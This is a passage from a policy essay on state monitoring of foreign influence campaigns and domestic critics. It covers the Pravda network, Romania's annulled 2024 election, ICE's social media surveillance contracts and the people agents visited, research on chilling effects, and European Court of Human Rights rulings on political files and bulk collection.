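The French government's planning body, the Haut-commissariat à la stratégie et au plan, calls Viginum essential but purely reactive in *Contre les ingérences, pour un nouveau bouclier démocratique, français et européen* (2026). The small unit still has to wait for a campaign to appear.

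### When the operators keep going

The Pravda network's campaign continued despite good detection and attribution. In February 2024, Viginum's *Portal Kombat* (2024) exposed a group of 193 websites that republished pro-Russian material, and Viginum traced the group to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab confirmed the connection in *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025). It found TigerWeb's logo on archived pages from the network's first sites, as well as a customer review of the company left by one of those sites.

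By then the Pravda network had expanded to countries including Japan and South Korea. Myth Detector's *Pravda Network* puts the network's output at about 5.1 million articles by August 2025. The EU imposed sanctions on TigerWeb and its founder in 2025, but according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), workaround websites let the network continue with little disruption.

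Rokh Solis depended on people believing that its accounts were French, so exposure seriously threatened it. A network that mass-produces articles is less vulnerable, because it can register a new address and readers who arrive from a search engine may never have heard of Viginum. Exposure can still help journalists, search companies and AI developers exclude the sites, but only if they act on it.

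### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 23% of the vote. He had polled at about 5% or less a few weeks earlier and had declared no campaign spending.

Ten days later, President Klaus Iohannis declassified documents from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. The domestic intelligence service described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them were created in 2016 but had done little until 11 November. One TikTok user had paid $381,000 in a month to people who promoted Georgescu. The interior ministry described another campaign, in which more than 100 influencers listed the qualities of a good president without naming anyone, while comments under their videos named Georgescu. The ministry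 compared this to a Russian campaign in Ukraine.

The documents suggested that a state had organised the promotion, and described Russia's hostility to Romania at length. They contained no evidence that Russia controlled the accounts.

On 2 December the Constitutional Court had confirmed the first-round result. On 6 December, after reading the documents, it annulled the whole election, although Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the second round. The judges found that manipulation and the opaque use of digital technology had distorted the vote and given one candidate an unfair advantage, and that the campaign's financing had broken the rules. They did not estimate how many votes the manipulation had changed.

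Later investigations supported some parts of the intelligence and undermined others. TikTok reported removing a network of about 27,000 accounts that had used a seller of fake engagement to promote Georgescu and a far-right party. This supports the claim that somebody had inflated Georgescu's popularity, but it does not show that a foreign state was responsible, because anyone can buy fake engagement.

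A Romanian party turned out to have paid for the influencer campaign that the interior ministry had presented as Russian-style interference. Two weeks after the annulment, the investigative site Snoop reported that tax officials had traced the money to the National Liberal Party, which was in government and had its own candidate. The party denied that it had meant to help Georgescu, and the agency it had hired said somebody had altered the campaign.

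In September 2025, prosecutors sent Georgescu to trial over an alleged plot to cause unrest after the annulment. He denied the allegation. The prosecutor general also described a broad Russian disinformation effort against Romania. That account strengthened the case that Russia had been active, but the charges did not depend on proof that Russia was responsible for Georgescu's votes.

Nobody has established how much the TikTok campaign mattered. Georgescu's jump from about 5% in the polls to 23% of the vote suggests a large effect, but polls can badly underestimate a little-known candidate, and many Romanians were angry with the main parties. When Romania held the election again in May 2025, the authorities had barred Georgescu and were watching TikTok closely. George Simion, another far-right candidate, who had promised to bring Georgescu into power, won 41% in the first round but lost the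 second. Some of those votes were probably a protest against the annulment, but the result suggests that far-right candidates had a lot of support that did not depend on the 2024 network.

Monitoring in Romania came too late and produced too little evidence. If the service's dates are right, it had 13 days between the first burst of activity and the vote, and most of the evidence was on public accounts. In mid-November, the authorities could have warned voters that unknown people were artificially promoting one candidate. They would have needed evidence of coordination and money, which they later had. Cancelling an election requires far more evidence, and the published documents showed neither who had run the campaign nor that it had changed the result.

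If a Romanian intelligence service had issued a warning criticising a candidate's supporters a week before the vote, it would have faced accusations of political bias, as Slovakia's hybrid-threat experts did, and would have had to publish enough evidence to answer them.

### Sweden's preparations for 2026

Sweden tries to prepare the public before a foreign influence campaign begins. Its Psychological Defence Agency, which opened in 2022, looks for such campaigns and trains officials and journalists to recognise them.

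Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency faced an early test when foreign accounts widely spread a false story that Swedish social workers were abducting Muslim children. The government publicly denied the story. But some of the people sharing it were parents in Sweden with real complaints about social services, so the agency could call the story false but could not treat everyone who repeated it as part of a foreign operation.

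Shortly before the 2026 vote, the agency published a poll in which 64% of Swedish adults thought foreign interference attempts that year were very or fairly likely (Euronews, *La Suède se prépare à des ingérences électorales dopées à l'IA*, 2026). The poll measured expectations, so it does not show that anyone interfered or that the training worked. People who expect manipulation may check a suspicious video before sharing it, or they may stop trusting genuine news. In experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) found that common measures against misinformation made people less likely to believe false claims, but also more sceptical of true ones.

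### Do influence campaigns change behaviour?

The best evidence on votes concerns the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts around the 2016 US presidential election. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users several times during the campaign and matched their answers to the posts that had appeared in their feeds. In the campaign's last month, the average user could have seen about four posts a day from Russian influence accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

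One per cent of the users accounted for 70% of exposure to the posts, and strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump, saw the most. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between seeing the posts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion for late 2017, using a survey of 1,239 American Twitter users. People who interacted with the Russian accounts did not change substantially on six measures of political attitudes and behaviour over a month. However, only a few dozen respondents interacted with the accounts that month, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

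These results fit research on ordinary campaigning. Kalla and Broockman (2018) analysed 49 field experiments on advertising and personal contact in American general elections, and their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. A fake account with few followers is unlikely to change more votes than professional campaigners who knock on doors.

One answer from defenders of monitoring is that a small effect can decide a close election. About 78,000 votes in three states decided the 2016 election, roughly 0.6% of the votes cast there. A simple survey of 1,500 people has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so it could not detect a shift of that size. This is true, but it shows only that a decisive effect was possible. Most of the posts went to people who had already chosen a side, which is a reason to doubt that such an effect occurred.

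The American studies also may not apply elsewhere. Kalla and Broockman found larger effects in primaries and referendums, where voters cannot simply follow their party. The first round in Romania was more like a primary, with many candidates, including an independent whom few people knew. TikTok shows people videos from accounts they do not follow, so a candidate can reach strangers much more easily than on Twitter in 2016.

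Long exposure may matter too. Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018) compared Ukrainian areas that could and could not receive Russian television and found that reception increased votes for pro-Russian parties in 2014. The broadcasts mainly persuaded people who already leaned towards Russia and may have dissuaded others. But people chose to watch this professional television for years, so the study is only weak evidence about the effects of a network of fake accounts.

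AI could make covert persuasion more effective. In experiments by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), a conversation with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters about four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, more than typical political advertisements do. The effects in Canada and Poland were around ten points. But the participants had agreed to discuss politics with an AI. A covert operator would first have to get strangers to talk to its accounts at length, which the Rokh Solis accounts did not manage.

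Many defenders also argue that votes are the wrong measure. Dhiver said the pro-Russian campaigns are meant to get talked about, and to blur the line between true and false, more than to make people believe a particular story. Ciftcisoy (2026), in *La guerre de l'information contre la France*, traces this approach to Soviet "active measures", which exploited existing divisions in Western societies. In the 1980s, for example, the KGB spread the story that American biological weapons research had produced the AIDS virus.

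Such campaigns can change behaviour without changing votes. In May 2016, the Internet Research Agency used two fake Facebook groups to organise opposing rallies outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and real people came to both. Rokh Solis tried something similar with its fake Islamists and fake Catholics. Nobody appears to have shown that such efforts make a whole society more divided. This would be hard to show because politicians and news media are also dividing people.

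If the operators want attention, a government that publicises them may be helping them. A warning about a post with no reactions could give it its first real audience. But some stories do spread. The European Digital Media Observatory's *Storm-1516* reports that several reached millions of views and that Western politicians repeated some of them. Governments should probably tell the platforms about every fake network, but warn the public only when a story has started to reach real people, and publish the full evidence after the vote.

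Monitoring can also miss the foreign influence that matters most. Dhiver said that Donald Trump's movement is powerful enough to affect French opinion without hidden accounts, and that its open support for candidates therefore falls outside Viginum's remit. That is a reasonable limit on a government agency, since people abroad are free to express opinions about French politics. But the concealed campaigns that Viginum looks for may have far less effect than one famous foreigner with a large following.

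To find out more, governments would need better evidence than likes and shares. Platforms record which users saw which posts. With users' consent, researchers could combine those records with surveys taken before and after an election, as Eady and colleagues did with Twitter. France could try this for its 2027 presidential election if researchers recruit volunteers before the campaign begins.

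## Who ends up being watched, and how does it affect speech?

An agency searching for attackers or covert campaigns also collects many posts by people with no connection to either. Opponents of monitoring mainly object that governments justify it by citing threats and then use it on their critics. Contractors' monitoring for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, is a good test of this objection because ICE put both its reasons and its requirements in writing.

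### What ICE asked for

In early 2025 ICE sought a contractor for internet "threat mitigation and monitoring services". It said that threats against its leaders, staff and buildings had grown over the previous two years, that many had begun online, and that people had since attacked its facilities and employees' homes.

Much of the request fits that purpose. The contractor had to report imminent threats immediately and find out how much personal information about senior leaders was online so that ICE could get it removed. ICE barred the contractor from entering restricted sites, contacting the people who wrote the posts, or posing as a real person.

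Other parts went much further. ICE wanted real-time analysis of "all social media activities", with opinions sorted into positive, neutral and negative, and regular figures on the "total number of negative references to ICE". It also wanted psychological profiles, the content of deleted messages, the Social Security numbers and likely relatives of people who made threats, and the websites those people had visited beforehand.

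Much of this predated the second Trump administration. ICE's list included StumbleUpon, a site that had closed in 2018. The Intercept found that the document was nearly identical to one from 2020, which had led to a $5.5 million contract with Barbaricum, a defence contractor. Another firm, Giant Oak, had searched for "derogatory" posts about the United States under both Trump's first administration and Biden's, to help with immigration decisions. ICE had probably been asking for counts of criticism for years, so the request is weak evidence of what the second Trump administration intended.

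ICE completed a more detailed work statement on 28 May 2025, which the Christian Science Monitor and the Investigations Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, described in an investigation published on 1 December 2026. According to YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026), the statement named nine platforms, including Facebook, X, Reddit and Bluesky. Contractors were to deliver daily summaries of negative references to ICE and track a user's emotions, topics and posting frequency over days, weeks or months. Focal News' *ICE Contractors Authorized to Track Social Media in Real Time* (2026) adds that contractors had to submit reports even when they had nothing to report.

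In August 2025 ICE reportedly approved the privacy rules for this work. The rules let its Office of Professional Responsibility, which normally investigates misconduct by ICE employees, run one-off searches on members of the public. People whose posts the contractors capture receive no direct notice. In September ICE gave the work to Amivero, a Virginia company, in an order worth up to $8.2 million over three years. Contract data list an average of 15 full-time staff.

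A separate ICE plan appeared in October 2025. NextShark's *ICE plans round-the-clock social media surveillance of immigrants, activists*, drawing on records obtained by Wired, describes a request for nearly 30 contractors to watch social media day and night from offices in Vermont and California to find people to deport. ICE was still gauging companies' interest. Bennett, in *How ICE’s plan to monitor social media 24/7 threatens privacy*, warned that such a programme could expand beyond immigration cases. That worry is reasonable, but the request is not evidence that ICE was monitoring critics.

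### The people agents visited

On 23 June 2026, two ICE agents came to a polling station in Syracuse, New York, where Paigelynne Gonyea was working during the primary elections. They had screenshots from her Instagram account and a file with her address, date of birth and what looked like an airport security photo of her. They told her to take down a post and asked her to sign a letter acknowledging that she "may" have broken federal law. Techdirt's *The Fake Free Speech President Has Unleashed ICE On Its Critics* quotes this account from a Wall Street Journal investigation.

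Gonyea could find only one post she had written about a particular agent. It called for the indictment of Jonathan Ross, who had shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis and whom a newspaper had already named. DHS later alleged that Gonyea had published Ross's home address, which she denies. If the department is right, it had a good reason to act, since publishing an officer's address can endanger the officer's family. But prosecutors have not charged her, and Focal News reports that she has had to file a records request to see the evidence. Her congressman, Mannion, complained to the department that the warning letter was vague, contained errors and had no agent's signature.

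On the same day, two agents went to the home of David Streever in Rochester. In January he had emailed Todd Lyons, then the acting head of ICE, comparing him to a Nazi official and predicting that Lyons's conscience would torment him. Streever was abroad, so agents traced his return flight, went to the airport to question him, and then tried the hotel he had listed on his arrival. NPR's *DHS defends investigating agency critics and giving them warning notices* (2026) reports that government lawyers defended such visits as a critical tool for preventing violence but did not argue that the email was a threat.

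Streever emailed ICE himself rather than being found by monitoring software, but his case shows how OPR treats hostile words that reach it. The official in charge of its investigations told the court that the office decided to investigate because the email had "potential threatening undertones" and the office had no information about Streever. Many angry posts would also meet that standard.

It is hard to judge how typical these cases are. *ICE has spun a massive surveillance web* (Lonsdorf, 2026) introduced an NPR review that compiled dozens of accounts from people caught up in the department's surveillance, including citizens critical of ICE. According to a court declaration cited in Talking Points Memo's *REVEALED*, OPR investigated at least 131 incidents of threats and doxxing between January 2025 and March 2026, or about nine a month. Some of the threats were real and led to convictions.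 The Journal also reported that contractors prepare daily reports and dossiers, but there is no public count of how many people they have written about or how many of those people had threatened anyone.

### Does the danger to staff justify it?

The danger to ICE agents is real. In September 2025 a gunman fired on ICE's field office in Dallas and killed two detainees, and officials said he had meant to hit agents. Any employer would want to know if somebody announced such an attack. Officials described handwritten notes and searches for apps that track ICE agents, but did not point to a public threat that monitoring could have caught.

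DHS says assaults on officers have risen by 1,300% since Trump returned to office. It also still cites an 8,000% rise in death threats, but YAC News reports that the department withheld the yearly number behind that figure when reporters asked for it. The rise could be from 1 threat to 81 or from 100 to 8,100, and the second would justify a much larger programme.

Even a large number of threats would not explain why ICE needs to count its critics. A defender could answer that a sudden burst of anger about one office may be an early sign of trouble there. That is plausible, but an hourly total of critical posts about each office would be enough to detect it, without recording who wrote them. In its early 2025 request, however, ICE gave the same contractor the job of both counting criticism and profiling individuals.

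The department denies that it conducts mass surveillance or tries to suppress free speech. Lyons told Congress in February that there was "no database for protesters" (NPR, 2026). According to ICE's privacy assessment, the two offices involved use tools that search for "threat-based keywords". This is hard to reconcile with the work statement, because a search for threats would miss most negative references to ICE. Perhaps ICE dropped part of its plan, or its list of threat words is very broad. Publishing the list would help settle this, but it would also help people who make threats avoid detection.

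Mary Ellen Callahan, a former chief privacy officer of the department who later served under Biden, said that threats against officers could not justify collecting personal information wholesale. Jeramie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, quoted in EPIC's *Inside ICE’s plan to monitor ‘all social media activities’*, said ICE appeared to be using threats as an excuse to pursue people who say things it dislikes. The visits to Gonyea and Streever support part of Scott's claim, since agents spent days on a man whose email their own lawyers did not call a threat. The visits do not show that ICE began the programme in bad faith.

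### Foreign students

Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department was starting an effort called "Catch and Revoke". Officials would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, and would cancel the visas of people who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups.

The categories soon widened. A timeline in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens* lists a directive of 25 March 2025 that told consular officers to review student applicants' social media for links to terrorism. On 11 September, another directive told them to take "appropriate action" over what noncitizens said about the assassination of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist. In October the State Department announced that it had revoked six people's visas over such comments,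 though mocking a murder victim, however ugly, is not evidence of a link to terrorism.

The checks also spread to more people. According to ILRC, a group that supports immigration lawyers, the State Department announced in June 2025 that it would review the online presence of all student and exchange visa applicants. In December, the department extended the reviews to people applying for visas to do specialised jobs.

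It is unclear how much the AI mattered. At a trial in July 2025, an official from Homeland Security Investigations, part of ICE, said his analysts had looked into student protesters by going through more than 5,000 names and had written reports on between 100 and 200 people. Most of the names came from Canary Mission, a website whose anonymous operators list people they consider hostile to Israel. In this part of the effort, then, analysts relied mostly on a private list where a monitoring programme would use software, and the list's operators had selected people for their opinions about one conflict.

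One of the students whom agents arrested that spring was Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University. She had co-written an article in the student newspaper criticising the university's response to the war in Gaza. She spent six weeks in detention. The Washington Post reported that, days before her arrest, a State Department office had found no evidence that she had supported a terrorist organisation.

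### Critics from the right and the left

The US Postal Inspection Service, which investigates mail theft and attacks on postal workers, ran an Internet Covert Operations Program. In March 2021 its analysts circulated a bulletin about protests planned for 20 March. They drew on posts from Parler, Telegram and Facebook, some by right-wing users, and noted that they had no intelligence to suggest the threats were legitimate. Yahoo News revealed the bulletin that April, and Republican members of Congress demanded an explanation.

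The Postal Service's inspector general concluded in 2022 that some of the programme's searches between February and April 2021 had exceeded the inspectors' legal authority. Analysts had searched for words such as "protest" without any term connecting the results to the mail. A defender could point out that the Capitol had been attacked that January, and that mail carriers have to work through any unrest on their routes.

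In Boston the main targets were on the left. Between 2014 and 2016 the police used Geofeedia, the mapping software that later lost its access to Facebook and Twitter data when the two companies cut it off. In 2018 the ACLU of Massachusetts published records of the police's search terms, which included #BlackLivesMatter, #MuslimLivesMatter and "ummah", an Arabic word for the Muslim community. The police also collected a post by Tito Jackson, a city councillor, about the protests in Ferguson, Missouri. A search for "ummah" might find posts by somebody planning an attack, but it might also find posts by people inviting friends to a mosque.

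The British government set up the Counter Disinformation Unit in 2019, and in 2020 the unit focused on the pandemic. Big Brother Watch, a London civil liberties group, used data requests to find out what the unit and related teams had recorded. Its 2023 report, *Ministry of Truth*, found entries about critics of the government's Covid policies, including David Davis, a Conservative MP and former minister. Ministers replied that the unit studied broad narratives and did not monitor individuals. The records suggest this distinction is hard to maintain, because officials who log examples of a narrative also log the people who express it.

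The government renamed the unit the National Security Online Information Team in 2023. During the riots of August 2024, its officials drew TikTok's attention to posts about asylum seekers and "two-tier" policing, the claim that police treat white protesters more harshly than others. A committee of the US House of Representatives published the officials' emails in 2025. The officials had a better case than in 2020, because rioters were attacking hotels that housed asylum seekers and false rumours had helped to start the violence. But accusing the police of bias is also ordinary political criticism, and left-wing protesters have made similar claims for decades.

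These cases span two countries and both main American parties, so the problem does not depend on one leader or ideology. They also differ in severity, since the State Department can cancel a student's visa, while the British officials could not punish anyone whose posts they logged.

### China and Russia

Authoritarian governments deliberately use similar tools on critics. In 2021 the Washington Post reviewed hundreds of Chinese procurement documents and found that state media, police and the military were buying systems to collect data on foreign targets from Western social media. One state media program, costing about $320,000, mined Twitter and Facebook to build a database of foreign journalists and academics.

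OpenAI has published further examples after banning accounts for misusing ChatGPT. In February 2025 it described users, probably in China, who asked for help with sales material and code for a monitoring tool. According to the sales material, the tool searched X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms for talk of protests about human rights in China and passed what it found to the Chinese authorities. In October 2025 OpenAI described a user who asked for help planning a system to track the movements of people linked to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. These reports are good evidence of what the users wanted, but OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had used the systems.

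In 2022, The New York Times reported on more than 160,000 leaked files from the Bashkortostan office of Roskomnadzor, Russia's internet regulator. Staff there labelled news outlets pro-government, anti-government or apolitical, and compiled information on people who criticised the government.

Those labels resemble the positive, neutral and negative ones that ICE requested. But the consequences are very different. Russian courts have imprisoned people for posts against the war in Ukraine, while Streever could sue the officials who had pursued him. The comparison still shows that a government can track dissent without special software, using only an ordinary sentiment classifier and a map of connections.

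### Why monitoring reaches critics

Vague instructions are one reason people who pose no threat end up being watched. ICE asked its contractor to look for "threats and/or disruptions" to its operations. A neighbour who posts that agents are parked outside a school may disrupt an arrest without threatening anyone. Jezebel's *Big Brother Is Watching Your Online Criticism of ICE Crackdowns* reports that officials monitoring the response to an immigration operation in New Orleans highlighted posts about whistle handouts, training in how to film agents and a hotline for reporting arrests. All of these could make the agents' work harder, so an analyst told to look for disruptions would be following instructions if they included them.

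Contractors also have little reason to avoid collecting too much. In its early 2025 request, ICE listed the statistics that the contractor should report, including the number of threats, negative references and posts supplied, but not how often it flagged a harmless person. A company could lose its contract for missing an attacker, while forwarding a thousand harmless posts makes it look busy. Few of the people in those posts can complain, because most will never find out.

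Because real threats are rare, most alerts will be false, as they are when software searches for attackers. Most false alerts will come from posts that resemble threats, and posts praising the agency rarely do. Most posts in the daily report will therefore come from critics, even if nobody wants to watch them.

An agency that looks for threats against itself is also likely to see menace in posts that a stranger would find merely rude. OPR works for the organisation that the posts attack, and its staff may know the people insulted. A separate police force could make the same mistake, but it has less reason to take the posts personally.

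Many of these cases became public only because somebody leaked, sued, complained or asked for records. They are good evidence of how monitoring goes wrong but not of how often, because a programme that monitors only real threats is unlikely to make the news.

### Do people say less when they think the state is watching?

According to ICE's privacy assessment, people can avoid collection only by not posting or by restricting who sees their posts. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit*, described this as opting out by not posting. Researchers call such withdrawal a chilling effect, meaning that people say, read or join less because they think they are being watched.

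The best-known study of the effect, Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), concerns reading. Penney, a legal scholar, counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose the subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from a list of words that DHS used to monitor social media. Views fell by about 20% after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of surveillance by the US National Security Agency, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same change.

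This is fairly strong evidence because it measures what people did, and the readers did not know they were being studied. But interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised readership just before Snowden's revelations, which would make the later fall look larger. The study also cannot show who stopped reading, or why.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar pattern in Google searches. They studied 282 search terms in 11 countries and had people rate how likely each term was to get the searcher into trouble. After June 2013, searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. The two studies used different data, so their agreement is less likely to be a coincidence, although both depend on the same event.

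Experiments can better isolate the cause. Elizabeth Stoycheff, a communication researcher, showed 255 people an invented Facebook post about American air strikes against Islamic State, and reminded some of them, chosen at random, that the government might monitor what they did online. She then asked how willing they would be to comment on the post or share it. In *Under Surveillance* (2016), she reported that the reminder mainly affected people who considered surveillance justified, making them less willing to speak when they thought most others disagreed with them.

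That result is surprising, since one might expect opponents of surveillance to be the most cautious. It suggests that monitoring could narrow debate by discouraging people with unpopular opinions from speaking. However, the sample was small and the effect depended on a combination of attitudes. Participants also only said whether they would comment on an invented post, and those who said no may still comment on a real one that makes them angry.

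Penney later asked 1,212 American internet users how they would react to several hypothetical situations. In *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (2017), 62% said government surveillance would make them less likely to speak or write about certain topics online, and 78% said they would be more careful about what they said. Government surveillance and personal legal notices had the strongest effects, and some people said they would hold back even if only a friend received a notice. People are poor at predicting their own behaviour, so the percentages are probably too high. The comparison between situations is more useful, and it suggests that a letter like the one agents gave Gonyea may deter more people than the monitoring itself, including people who only hear about the letter.

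Research on harsher punishment casts some doubt on that. *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent* (2020), by Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel, examined Twitter activity after Saudi Arabia imprisoned well-known critics between 2010 and 2017. It found that those imprisoned criticised the government less after their release, but their followers did not, and some became more critical. Arrests can draw attention to a cause, and Streever's case became national news after the agents' visit. But the people who follow a famous dissident are unusually committed, and someone with mild opinions who could lose a visa may react differently.

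Some newer evidence about people in that position comes from American trade unions, which sued in October 2025 over the monitoring of noncitizens' speech and cited surveys of their own members. In the United Auto Workers, which represents many graduate students, more than 60% of respondents who knew about the programme said they had changed what they did on social media. In the Communications Workers of America, more than 30% said so. The most worried members may have been more likely to answer, and the unions wanted evidence for their case. Even so, the respondents were describing changes they had already made because of a real programme, which makes their answers more relevant than reactions to a hypothetical one.

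The effects of surveillance can also outlast the government responsible. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared neighbouring areas of East Germany where the secret police, the Stasi, had employed different numbers of informers. They found that long after reunification, people in the more heavily watched areas trusted others less. But an informer could be a colleague or a friend, so software that reads public posts may do less damage to people's trust in each other.

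Fear of the state is only one reason people keep quiet. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey of 1,801 American adults, 86% were willing to discuss Snowden's revelations in person, but only 42% of those who used Facebook or Twitter were willing to post about them there. Many worried about how friends and followers would respond. Someone who deletes a post about ICE may be worried about its agents, an employer or a relative seeing it.

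Together, these studies make it likely that people who know about government monitoring read and say somewhat less. They do not show how much any particular monitoring programme reduces speech, because nobody can count the posts that people decided not to write. Some of what a programme deters may be real threats, which would be a benefit, and most of these studies do not separate threats from lawful opinions. A government could learn more by surveying the same people before and after it announces a programme, and comparing them with people the programme does not cover.

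### Is a public post fair game?

Defenders reply that anyone can read a public post, so a government official may read it too. The Blaze's *No, ICE isn’t terrorizing innocent families with social media surveillance* dismissed as sensationalistic a report that ICE was watching millions of accounts. A rule that barred officials from looking at public posts would stop ICE from seeing threats against its own agents that everyone else could see, and it would also protect people who openly plan violence.

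This argument works well for a single post, but Gonyea's experience involved much more. Any of her followers could have seen what she wrote about Ross, but none of them could have combined it with her date of birth and an airport photograph, or sent two armed officers to her workplace. People who post in public accept, and may even hope, that strangers will read their words, but that doesn't mean they have agreed to a government file on themselves. The difference is largest for bulk monitoring, in which software creates the file before anyone has a reason to suspect the author.

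Defenders also say that the tools are neutral and that policy is to blame for abuse. There is much truth in this. The Boston police chose to search for #MuslimLivesMatter, and could have used the same software to search for "bomb" near a stadium. ICE could remove the count of negative references from its contract and still receive reports of every threat. Banning one product would achieve little if officials could pursue the same people with another, or with a list from a private website.

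But software also changes which policies are practical. Without it, an office of 15 people could not follow criticism of ICE across nine platforms every day. Once the system is running, a new minister or director can redirect it by changing a list of search terms, which takes minutes and may leave no public trace. To do the same with human readers, a government would have to hire and instruct hundreds of people, some of whom would probably object or talk to a journalist.

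Better software could reduce accidental monitoring of critics. A language model can distinguish "abolish ICE" from "I know where this agent sleeps" far more reliably than a sentiment score can, so an agency looking only for threats could discard most other posts immediately. An agency that wants a list of critics could use the same model to make a more accurate one. Outsiders cannot tell which an agency is doing unless an independent reviewer can inspect its search terms and the records it keeps.

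## What does the law allow?

A British police officer who glances at a stranger's public post has probably not interfered with any legal right. If the officer copies the post into a file under the stranger's name, the police must justify doing so under European human rights law. An American officer could do the same without a warrant, and the stranger would have to rely on other, narrower rules for protection.

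### When a public post becomes part of private life

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, protects private life. In *P.G. and J.H. v. the United Kingdom* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights reasoned that people walking down a street expect passers-by to see them, and that a guard watching the street through a camera is much the same. But the court added that private life may be affected once somebody makes a systematic or permanent record of what happened in public.

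In 2006, the European Court of Human Rights applied this idea to political files in *Segerstedt-Wiberg and Others v. Sweden*. Five people had learned that the Swedish security police kept information on them. One of them, Bengt Frejd, chaired a sports club and belonged to a small communist party. His file included press cuttings, an appeal by Gothenburg's sports clubs for lower pitch fees, and a list of people at a handball league's spring meeting. The Court held that the information in such files, even where it had been public, concerned private life because the authorities had systematically collected and stored it.

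A program can copy public posts into a searchable database much faster than officials could by hand. In Europe, a government cannot justify this collection simply by saying that anyone could have read the posts.

### What a government has to show

Article 8 allows a government to interfere with private life on three conditions. The measure must have a basis in law, and people must be able to find that law and foresee roughly how officials will use it. It must pursue a legitimate aim, such as national security or preventing crime. It must also be necessary in a democratic society, which means that it meets a pressing need and that the harm to people's rights is proportionate to what it achieves.

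Sweden met the first two conditions. Its law let the security police register people for "special reasons", which the five applicants said could cover almost anybody. The Court accepted the wording because Swedish law also limited the register's purposes and banned entries based only on a person's political opinions.

On necessity, Sweden lost in four of the five cases:

| Person | What the police kept | Was it necessary to keep it? |
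|---|---|---|
| Ingrid Segerstedt-Wiberg | Bomb threats against her in 1990 | Yes, partly for her own protection |
| Per Nygren | His attendance at a political meeting in Warsaw in 1967 | No, given the nature and age of the information |
| Staffan Ehnebom and Bengt Frejd | Their membership of the communist party | No, because the government's only evidence of danger was the party's programme |
| Herman Schmid | A claim that he had advocated violence at demonstrations in 1969 | No, because the claim was 30 years old |

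Schmid denied the claim. He was a pacifist who had gone to prison three times for refusing military service.

Fabián and Mintal called the capacity to monitor social media a necessary condition of security, but the Court used "necessary" differently. It did not doubt that Sweden needed a security police. It asked whether Sweden needed to keep these particular records, and it said that secret surveillance of citizens must be "strictly necessary for safeguarding the democratic institutions". A government could justify monitoring in general and still have no good reason to store most of what its software collects.

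The applicants also complained that the files violated their freedom of expression and association, though they had no specific evidence that the files had stopped them from saying or joining anything. The Court still ruled for four of them, because unjustified storage of data about someone's politics automatically violates those freedoms too. They therefore did not have to prove a chilling effect, which is hard to measure.

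The judgment did, however, allow Sweden to refuse to tell the applicants everything it held on them, since full disclosure might undermine its surveillance. But Sweden had to give them an effective way to complain, which it had not done. The board that supervised the register could not order the police to delete anything.

### Protesters and bulk collection

British police kept records of protests attended by John Catt, a peace campaigner in his nineties with no convictions. Many of the protests were against an arms factory in Brighton, and some of these had turned violent. In *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had reason to collect the information but ruled that they should not have kept it. Catt was not a danger to anyone, the records revealed his political opinions, and the police had no firm deadline for deleting them.

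*Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) is closer to social media monitoring. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester who was facing prison. Police monitoring the internet found pictures of this on a public Telegram channel, identified Glukhin, and arrested him in the metro a week after the protest. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €280, for not giving notice of his one-man demonstration.

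The Strasbourg court concluded that the police had probably used facial recognition to identify Glukhin from the pictures and to find him in the metro. It ruled that this violated his privacy and his freedom of expression, since the protest was peaceful and the offence minor. The judges put great weight on how intrusive facial recognition is. The outcome would be harder to predict if the police had only saved the pictures and looked up the account's owner.

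Neither case involved scanning millions of people's posts. The nearest precedent for that is *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), about GCHQ's bulk interception of private communications. The Court did not ban bulk interception, but it required safeguards at every stage because the intrusion grows as a message passes from automatic collection, through searches, to an analyst who reads it. Britain's system failed because a minister, rather than somebody independent of the government, approved the warrants, and because it did not properly control the search terms, particularly those that referred to a known person.

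Because these were private messages, the Court might require fewer safeguards for public posts, but its reasoning applies well to them too. Collecting posts in bulk is not automatically illegal in Europe, but the search terms need independent oversight.

### EU rules for the police

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 turns many of these principles into detailed rules for police forces and prosecutors. Police and prosecutors may process personal data only when they need it for a task the law gives them. They must set time limits for deleting the data or reviewing whether they still need it, and as far as possible must distinguish suspects' data from that of witnesses and other people. They may not base a decision that seriously harms someone on software alone unless a law allows it and gives that person at least the right to have a human intervene.

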